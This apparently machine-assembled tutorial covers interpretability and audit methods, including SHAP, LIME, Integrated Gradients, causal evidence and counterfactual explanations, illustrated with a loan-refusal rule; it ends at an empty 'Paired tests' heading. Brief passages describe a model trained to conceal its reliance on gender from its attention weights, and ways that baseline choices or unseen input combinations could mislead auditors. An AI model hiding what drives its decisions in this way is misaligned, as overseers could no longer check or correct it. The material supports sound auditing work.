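# What Interpretability and Audits Can Show About the Reasons for a Model's Decisions

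## Decisions, reasons and kinds of evidence

Interpretability is the study of how learned models, the programs behind most of what people now call artificial intelligence, produce their outputs. An audit examines such a model to check whether it meets a standard, such as a law against discrimination. People use both to find out why a model refused a loan, ranked a job candidate or took some other action. The techniques range from scores that rank the inputs by importance to experiments on the numbers inside the model. These techniques support different claims, and much of the confusion about them arises because everyday words like "reason" and "because" have several meanings.

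### What a learned model is

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure has fitted to data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote by hand. The USCC, a US government commission, defines parameters in its plain-English *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) as the learned values that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model on new data.

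Most large models are neural networks, which work in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its parameters and passes a new list to the next layer. The intermediate lists are called activations. If x is the input and a₀ = x, then aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁) for each layer k in turn, where the parameters fix the function fₖ, and the last activation is the output y. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on which claims interpretability research can justify, uses similar notation.

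Suppose a lender's network receives an income of 30 and debts of 12, both in thousands, and its first layer computes 2 × 30 − 3 × 12 = 24. The 2 and the −3 are parameters, which are the same for every applicant. The 24 is part of the activation, which depends on the applicant's income and debts. Someone with black-box access to this network can see only the inputs and the final answer, while someone with white-box access can also see the parameters and activations.

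Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In the USCC's example, "unbelievable" may be split into "un", "believe" and "able". The model uses the tokens so far to predict which token is likely to come next. The surrounding software adds a token to the text based on this prediction, then runs the model again until the reply is complete.

A model's output is a decision when it determines which of several courses a person or machine takes, either directly or through a rule that someone has attached to it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) contrasts a medical model that allocates scarce organs to people on a waiting list with one that estimates when a patient will die. The allocation is already a decision, but the estimate becomes one only when someone attaches a rule to it, such as that the hospital offers palliative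 care to every patient above a certain risk. Similarly, a command written by a language model becomes a decision when connected software carries it out, whereas a poem decides nothing. The distinction matters for explanation because an unwelcome result may depend as much on a cut-off that people chose as on the number the model produced.

### A refusal with nothing hidden

Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans, and the finished model amounts to a rule of two lines:

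> Approve if income is above the threshold AND the postcode is on the favoured list.
> Otherwise, refuse.

An applicant comes along whose income is below the threshold and whose postcode is not on the list. The model refuses.

No working model of any size is this easy to read. Anyone can take in the whole procedure in a few seconds, yet the question "Why was the applicant refused?" still has several correct answers. One can cite the low income, the unlisted postcode, or both. An analyst may want to divide the responsibility between the two conditions, the applicant would rather know what to change before trying again, and a regulator may care mostly about why the lender has a list of favoured postcodes. They can agree on every fact about the model and still give different answers, because they are answering different questions. A technique that made a huge network as legible as these two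 lines would therefore solve only part of the problem, because it would not settle which question to answer.

### Three senses of "reason"

Philosophers of action have long dealt with the same problem in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason by the question each answers. A normative reason is, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the action, and it doesn't have to favour the action or have figured in the person's thinking.

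An example from Babic and colleagues shows how much motivating, explanatory and normative reasons can differ. John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He could ask his doctor for a test but can't be bothered. Instead, when a donation van visits his university, he gives blood for the first time, knowing that the service will test it and notify him if he is infected. His motivating reason is that the service will tell him whether he has the disease. The explanatory reason is that he believes he may be infected; without that belief, he would not have donated. The normative reasons include patients' need for blood, which favours donating but played no part in his plan, and the risk of infecting a patient, which counts against it. Since a doctor's test would have answered his question without that risk, Babic and colleagues conclude that he had most reason to go to the doctor first.

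Babic and colleagues treat "explanatory" and "motivating" reasons as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them, using Shakespeare's Othello as an example. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief is the explanatory reason for the murder, but his motivating reason is the infidelity itself, which never took place.

This distinction is useful for learned models. An explanatory reason for a model's decision is a factor that caused the decision, and we can look for such factors without first deciding whether a model can act in the light of considerations. Readers of explanations tend to assume an answer to that question without noticing. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a translation model that consistently renders "doctor" with masculine endings. A user may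 think the model believes that all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

In the lending example, the low income is an explanatory reason for the refusal. If people on such incomes often fail to repay, that is a normative reason for refusing, even if the model had never used income. Motivating reasons belong most clearly to the managers who adopted the model, who may have wanted to reduce defaults or to avoid lending in certain neighbourhoods. Justifying a decision means showing that good and permissible reasons support it, so justification draws on normative reasons.

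### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation of a model's decision is primarily a claim about explanatory reasons, and whether it is true is a separate question from whether it persuades people. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, distinguishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a human reader.

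They offer two extreme cases to show that faithfulness and plausibility don't guarantee each other. A copy of all the model's weights (the bulk of its parameters) would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but readers would learn nothing from it. Alternatively, one could ask readers which factors they would have relied on and present their answer as the explanation of the model. They would find it entirely plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model. A lender's letter that cited a short credit history would be of this second kind, because applicants expect such reasons and the two-line rule doesn't use credit history.

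Readers cannot judge whether an explanation is true by how odd it seems. Suppose an explanation attributes a model's verdict on a product review to the words "the" and "a" and not to "awesome". The explanation may be wrong, or the model may really rely on those words because of an accidental pattern in its training data. Finding out requires a test on the model, and researchers have not agreed on one. Lyu and colleagues report that the field has no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, that researchers usually define it through whichever measurement they use, and that the measurements often give inconsistent results. Some tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful but cannot show that it is faithful.

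Attention weights are internal numbers that govern how much a model's processing of one token draws on another, and people often read them as a guide to what mattered in a decision. In an experiment that the survey describes, Pruthi and other researchers trained a model to give very little attention weight to words such as "he" and "she" while still relying on gender. Anyone who treated the weights as an explanation would have wrongly concluded that the model was free of this bias.

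Readers need more from an explanation than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg examine models in two parts, where a selector picks out some words of a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received nothing else. But suppose a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. If "Iran" is correlated with negative reviews in the training data, the selector may in effect classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the classification, but the reader sees only "disappointed" highlighted, which looks like a reasonable basis for it.

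The film review is invented, but some of Jacovi and Goldberg's measurements suggest that the worry behind it has some basis. They trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words, not the words themselves. For one model, on a news-sorting task where random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, the classifier was right about 35 percent of the time. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that the design allows the predictor to exploit those positions, not that it does so. So a claim of faithfulness has to specify which step of the process the explanation is faithful to.

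### Three levels of causal evidence

Explanatory reasons are causes, and evidence about causes varies in strength. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability research on language models and hold that evidence from one level does not justify a claim on the level above. Their example is a model that refuses some harmful requests and complies with others.

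At the level of association, researchers observe the model without intervening. They record an internal state h while the model answers many prompts, and check whether h helps predict y, where y is the model's choice to decline or comply. Formally, they test whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, they can say that an observer could predict the response from this layer, but not that the layer produces the response, because some earlier step could be influencing both.

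In an intervention, the researchers overwrite h with a chosen value h′, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare p(y | do(h = h′)) with p(y). The "do" means that they set the value rather than observing it. A difference shows that, under the test conditions, changing this state changes how often the model declines. It does not show that this is the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt built to get past the model's safeguards.

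A counterfactual question is about one case that has already happened. For example, if the model gave harmful help on a certain prompt, would it have declined if h had been different? Pearl's procedure answers such a question in three steps: inferring from the record what else was at work in that run, changing h, and recomputing the outcome with everything else held fixed. The answer holds for that run, and extending it to others requires further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really findings about interventions, because the standard experiments carry out the second step but lack the causal model that the other two require.

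A computer program given the same input and the same random numbers repeats its run exactly, so an experimenter can change one value and see the effect. The hard part is deciding what to hold fixed. An experimenter can easily raise the refused applicant's income in the file and leave the postcode alone. But if the applicant had earned more, they might also have lived somewhere else, and rerunning the lender's model cannot show whether they would have.

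Evidence of the right kind may also fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Identifiability is the condition that the evidence rules out every explanation but one.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them supports. The count is rough because language models did the initial classifying, under human oversight, and the papers were not a systematic sample. They attribute the gap more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. The ambiguity is usually in the verb. For example, "the model encodes sentiment" may mean only that an observer can recover a text's sentiment from the activations, or it may mean that the model's own computation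 depends on that information.

### The claims that people make

People use interpretability and audits to support at least seven claims about a decision such as the lender's, and evidence that establishes one may not help establish the next.

1. An input mattered: the applicant's income, say, contributed to the refusal.
2. A change would have altered the result, so that with a different income or another postcode the applicant would have got the loan.
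3. The model holds or uses a certain piece of information. It might have no entry for ethnicity and still pick it up from postcodes.
4. The model computed the result in this way, through these internal steps and not some others.
5. The model's own account is true. This arises with language models, which can write out reasons for what they do.
6. People can control the model, for instance by finding the part that responds to postcodes and switching it off without upsetting the rest.
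7. The decision was justified.

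## Which inputs a decision is credited to

The most common way to support a claim that an input mattered is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the model's output. For an applicant's file x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution is a list (φ₁, …, φₙ) in which φᵢ is the share of xᵢ. For example, the list might give income −0.3 and postcode −0.1 towards approval. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who were asked about their use of explanation methods. Of these, 70.6 percent reported using feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques for it. There are so many because "share" has no single meaning, and each technique defines it by a different calculation.

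### Slopes and local approximations

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each input moves slightly while the others stay fixed. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂).

In a nonlinear model, the slope at one point may be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x no credit, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The problem is worse for the lender's two-line rule, because its output jumps at the income threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is 0 for practically every applicant.

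LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, covers a wider neighbourhood. To explain how a model classified a text, LIME software does the following:

1. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It weights each copy by its similarity to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
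4. It fits a linear formula, using only a few of the words, to the weighted results. The coefficients in this formula are the scores.

LIME needs only black-box access. But if the model's output is highly nonlinear even near the original text, no linear formula will fit it well. The choice of what to delete also limits what LIME can find. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME tests an image by greying out groups of patches, so no set of patches can explain a decision that depends on the tint of the whole picture.

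### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

To deal with flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a straight line to the input x from a reference input x′, called the baseline:

> IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is ½, the distance is 2, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. If f is continuous, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. The lender's rule isn't continuous, so Integrated Gradients can't be relied on to divide up its decisions.

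An attribution of this kind therefore depends on a baseline, which the analyst has to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral input for which the output is near zero, such as an all-black image for a network that recognises objects. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets a score of 0, however much the model relies on dark areas. A neutral input is harder to define for a loan application, since an applicant with no income is not neutral.

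### Shapley values and the refused applicant

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to model inputs under the name SHAP. The calculation starts from the baseline, switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, and credits each input with the change in output at its switch. Since the order of switching can matter, the calculation averages over all possible orders. For n inputs, this gives:

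> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The lender's rule outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The applicant fails both conditions. In the first case, the baseline is an applicant who passes both, so the output changes from 1 for the baseline to 0 for the applicant.

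| Order of switching | Output at each stage | Change credited to income | Change credited to postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 1 → 0 → 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Postcode, then income | 1 → 0 → 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | | −½ | −½ |

By the formula, income gets a score of ½ × (0 − 1) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −½, and postcode gets the same. The two scores add up to −1, which is the applicant's output minus the baseline's.

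Now suppose the baseline applicant has a high income but an unlisted postcode. The rule refuses this person too, so the output starts at 0. It stays there whichever input is switched first, so both scores are 0. The same happens if the baseline applicant has a listed postcode and a low income.

Both calculations are right. The first divides the difference in outcome between this applicant and a successful one between income and postcode. The second compares two applicants whom the lender refused, so there is no difference in outcome to divide. A reader who saw only the second pair of scores might conclude that the lender ignores income and postcode, although they are the only inputs it uses.

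SHAP software usually averages over a set of baseline applicants. If a fifth of them pass both conditions, each score is −½ × 1/5 = −0.1. If the set contains only applicants the lender has refused, each score is 0. A lender could therefore play down its use of postcodes by choosing a different baseline set, without changing the model.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only scores of their general type with three properties. The scores add up to the output, an absent input gets 0, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. They also show that LIME produces Shapley values if it weights its samples in one particular way. The proof leaves open the choice of v, which includes the choice of baseline, so it doesn't settle which method is correct, though people sometimes take it to.

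Methods based on different reasonable properties can give the same inputs different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. x₁ is the smaller value along that line, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the minimum stays at 0 until both inputs have been switched from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

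### Why a score does not predict the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score does not, in general, imply that raising the input would raise the output, and that a score of zero does not, in general, imply that the output does not depend on the input. Many people make these inferences. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

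Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

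The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces farther away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods work well for them.

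Suppose that a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls with income near a particular applicant, and decides by some rule that looks only at the attribution. Let the specificity be the rule's chance of recognising a rising model, and the sensitivity its chance of recognising a falling one, each taken for the worst case among the models in question. The theorem states that

> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

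Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would score ½ on both, and so would do just as well.

The idea of the proof is visible in a model with one input. Say that the applicant earns 30 thousand and the baseline applicant earns 50 thousand. Completeness then forces the score to equal f(30) − f(50), whatever happens in between. Here are three invented models, each with straight lines between the points shown:

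| Model | Output at 30 | Output at 35 | Output at 50 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

A small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, though income has the same positive score in both. Under model C, income has a score of 0, yet a small raise would help more than under A. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can build a model with any combination of local behaviour and score by keeping the function the same near the applicant and changing it farther away. Linearity extends the construction to files with many inputs, because if the output depends on income alone, income gets the same score it would get as the only input.

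The theorem is about worst cases, so it can't rule out that training favours models whose scores are more informative than those of models A, B and C, which may seem contrived. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the score can disagree with the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on networks trained in the ordinary way, ten for each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved one input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded how the output actually changed. They then checked whether the attributions could predict the direction of the change, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

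SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, every method was close to chance. So the problem also occurs outside contrived models, though these experiments used small networks and covered only two questions.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. To test whether the output depends on an input, an auditor runs the model on randomly chosen nearby values and checks whether the output ever changes by more than a tolerance ε. The test requires a limit L on how fast the output can change. With n queries over a range δ, it never raises a false alarm and detects a real dependence with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ. If L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect over 90 percent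 of real dependences on a single input. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten inputs.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a user must already know about a model for a score to add anything. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of outputs, on a finite sample of cases, that the model's decision alone left open. SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees whose depth has a known limit. Gradients, similarly, become informative once there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. The lender's rule is a tree of depth two, so SHAP scores are informative for anyone who knows this. But people mostly want explanations of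 models for which they have no such guarantee.

### Tests against known answers

Researchers can also test attribution methods on models for which they already know part of the answer. An early test examined saliency maps, which are attributions for images, drawn as pictures in which the highest-scoring pixels stand out. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. According to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the parameters or the training data.

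*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because the map can change with the parameters and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, set a harder test by building datasets in which they knew what an accurate model had to rely on. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could help a model predict them. They then altered the pictures with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A model that was right more than 95 percent of the time had to be relying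 almost entirely on the alteration, so a correct attribution would put nearly all its weight on the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, putting an average of 69 percent of its weight on altered regions that covered 40 percent of the image. None of the methods came consistently close to 100 percent, and they were generally worse at showing that a model had relied on the absence of a watermark than on its presence.

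A similar experiment used beer reviews, also with random labels. Every article became "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in reviews labeled negative. The trained model predicted the labels correctly over 97 percent of the time, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the model's attention weight, so the attention weights gave almost no hint that the model relied on articles.

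These experiments used older and smaller networks, but a more recent test also had mixed results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. The test used 100 pairs of inputs that differed by one small edit, and measured how often SHAP ranked a feature affected by the edit above a randomly chosen one, where guessing would score 0.5. As in the watermark experiments, attribution was less accurate for what was missing. SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.520 when it removed something.

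### Inputs that never occur

Both LIME and SHAP run the model on inputs that nobody submitted, such as texts with words missing, or the applicant's income combined with someone else's postcode. Some of these may be unlike anything in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. A model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an analyst explains each decision by replacing the word with a special "mask" symbol. The model has never seen this symbol in this task, so its output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. These accidents affect every score, but readers assume that the scores reflect what the model learned from its data.

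Their solution is to include inputs with masked words in the training data. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets and made the models' outputs for masked inputs much more stable. However, it produces a different model, so it can't help explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

Günther and colleagues show how much SHAP scores can depend on combinations of inputs that never occur. If two inputs are always equal in real data, two models could agree on every real case and differ only where the inputs are unequal, and SHAP could still score the inputs differently for each model. Someone could exploit this to mislead an auditor.

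An analyst can avoid unrealistic combinations by filling in the missing inputs with values that are likely given the known ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, but then assume for convenience that the inputs are independent. Filling in likely values, however, can give a score to an input the model never uses. If a lender's model used only income, and people in certain postcodes tended to earn less, learning the postcode would change the expected output, so the postcode would get a score. When inputs are correlated, an analyst therefore has to choose between running the model on unrealistic combinations and crediting inputs it ignores.

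### When methods disagree

Methods define "share" in different ways, so they often disagree about the same decision. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two ways of computing Shapley values, on data that included German credit records, and found that they sometimes disagreed even on whether a given range of values counted for or against an outcome. Agreement between methods makes it less likely that a score is an artefact of one technique, but the score can still be wrong, because methods that rely on the same assumption can make the same errors.

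Some of the disagreement is noise. LIME draws random samples, so running it twice on the same decision can give different scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped people's ages into bands and measured how the scores changed. LIME's scores for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's did. Grouping the ages changed LIME's ranking of the inputs less than running LIME again did, which an analyst could easily mistake for robustness.

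The choice of model can also cause disagreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but receive different SHAP scores. If a lender replaces one such model with another, applicants may get the same decisions with different explanations.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a language model's output is a whole sequence, so the analyst has to choose between explaining the probability of one token, the probability of the full answer, and the correctness of the answer. The analyst also has to choose whether to score tokens, sentences or entire documents, and each of these choices leads to a different attribution.

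Practitioners have little guidance on this. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9 percent of respondents had chosen their method for ease of use or good documentation, and 29.4 percent because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

### Facts about the model and facts about the world

Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only the model, which may be wrong about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 percent drew conclusions about the data itself, such as which features of a phone customers prefer.

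In simulated data where the true effect of each input was known and linear, SHAP and LIME scores often failed to match the true effects, even in sign, and even when the model predicted well and the inputs were independent. For SHAP, this happens because the score depends on how an input compares with its average. In a linear model with independent inputs, the score of input i is wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ). If each extra thousand of income adds 0.01 to the approval score and the average income is 40 thousand, someone who earns 30 thousand gets a SHAP score for income of 0.01 × (30 − 40) = −0.1. The negative score is correct for this person, whose income is below average, but anyone who read it as "income lowers the chance of approval" would have the relationship backwards.

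Dividing the score by the difference from the average recovers the weight: −0.1 / −10 = 0.01. Ragodos and colleagues found that this and similar corrections reduce the problem but do not remove it. They recommend using attributions only to suggest hypotheses about the world, which researchers then test by other means.

### Shortcuts that attributions helped to expose

Attributions have been most useful for suggesting what to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts didn't reveal a problem, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. A count of the training data, which didn't depend on LIME, showed why the model might use them. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

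During the pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to examine such models and concluded that they relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease. The models' performance supported this conclusion, since they appeared accurate at first but failed on images from new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a model on outside data is not enough to show that it uses medically relevant signs. Attributions can therefore raise suspicions that accuracy tests alone would not.

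Saliency maps may provide only a suspicion about what a model relies on. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, they consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas such as the lower lungs, but some also highlighted heart-monitor wiring, tubing and written annotations. The study describes these only as possible shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues recommend first trying an attribution method on a model that is certain to rely on a known artefact, to check that the method can find it. Once someone suspects a particular artefact, such as the wiring, they can test for it directly by comparing the model's outputs on pairs of images with and without it.

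## What would have changed the decision

An applicant who was refused a loan may care less about how much each of their details contributed to the refusal than about what would have got them the loan. A decision depends counterfactually on an input if changing only that input would have changed the decision. In symbols, f(x) ≠ f(x′), where x′ differs from x only in that input. The claim is always about a particular change, since a decision might depend on whether someone earns 30 or 50 thousand but not on whether they earn 30 or 31 thousand.

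Importance scores don't show what would have changed the decision. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an input can score zero even though changing it would alter the output. The lender's two-line rule shows that the reverse can also happen.

### Two causes that hide each other

The rule gives the following decisions:

| Income | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlisted | Refuse (the actual applicant) |
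| High | Unlisted | Refuse |
| Low | Listed | Refuse |
| High | Listed | Approve |

A higher income alone moves the applicant to the second row, and a listed postcode alone moves them to the third. Both rows end in refusal, so the decision doesn't depend counterfactually on either input. Shapley values measured against a successful applicant still attribute half of the decision to each input. Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination because two causes are present and either would have been enough alone.

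Overdetermination is a problem for "but for" tests, which count something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 employment case in which the US Supreme Court described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". By this test, neither the applicant's income nor their postcode caused the refusal, even though the rule uses nothing else. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that their postcode made no difference, and then say the same about their income.

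US employment law also has a broader test. Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination, covers cases in which race or sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*).

A tester can uncover the hidden dependence by changing both the applicant's income and the postcode. Once the income is set high enough to pass, switching the postcode changes the decision. An auditor who varied the postcode only in files with low incomes would miss this.

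Even the two-step test can't establish whether the postcode played a part in this refusal. One program might check the income, find it too low and stop without reading the postcode. Another might check both, and only then would the postcode have played a part. The two programs would give the same answers in all four rows, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

### The nearest file that would have passed

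*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations explain automated decisions by describing a change that would have reversed them. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation can describe changes to several inputs at once, so it can deal with overdetermination. The applicant in the table would learn that they needed both a higher income and a listed postcode.

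Usually a great many altered files would have passed, and Wachter and colleagues look for the one nearest to the original. For a model f, an original file x and a desired output y′, they solve

> min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large when the output for the altered file x′ is far from the desired output y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The software finds the x′ with the smallest total, raises λ to give the first term more weight, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

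The result depends on the choice of d. Take the applicant with an income of 30 thousand and debts of 12 thousand, for whom a network computed 2 × 30 − 3 × 12 = 24, and suppose that the lender approves anyone who scores 36. The applicant needs 12 more points. Three reasonable measures of distance give three different explanations:

| Measure of distance | Nearest file that passes |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, in thousands | Debts lower by 4 |
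| Sum of the squared changes | Income higher by 1.85 and debts lower by 2.77 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the input's typical variation (here 10 for income and 4 for debts) | Income higher by 6 |

Wachter and colleagues suggest the last of these as a first choice. They measure typical variation by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median. Adding up plain changes rather than squared ones tends to alter only a few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

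Several files may also tie for nearest. If the typical variation were 6 for income and 4 for debts, then raising income by 6, cutting debts by 4 and every mixture of the two that reaches 36 would be equally near. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one might involve something they cannot change.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" compares ways to measure the distance between a person's real data and the changed data that would have led to a different decision. It tests them on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One test looked for the closest changes that would have given an average prediction to a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With squared distance, the changes included raising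 the grade average to 5.3, which is outside the normal range. With the distance the paper recommends, the grade average stayed the same, the exam score rose to 33.5 and the student's race changed to white.

A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to reach the other result. For example, the same network produced counterfactuals for white students that changed only their exam scores.

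All of these explanations describe changes to a file, which may differ greatly from changes in a person's life. Wachter and colleagues treat the inputs as independent and don't model how one circumstance affects another. This works well for an applicant checking the file for mistakes, since correcting a wrongly recorded income doesn't change anything else. It works less well for someone who plans to earn more, because a better-paid job may also bring a new postcode or a car loan. Wachter and colleagues suggest combining changes in income with changes in career to make the alternative realistic, but they think it would be too much to require lenders to model the causal links between people's circumstances accurately. The lender may also have replaced its decision model by the time the applicant returns.

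### Paired tests

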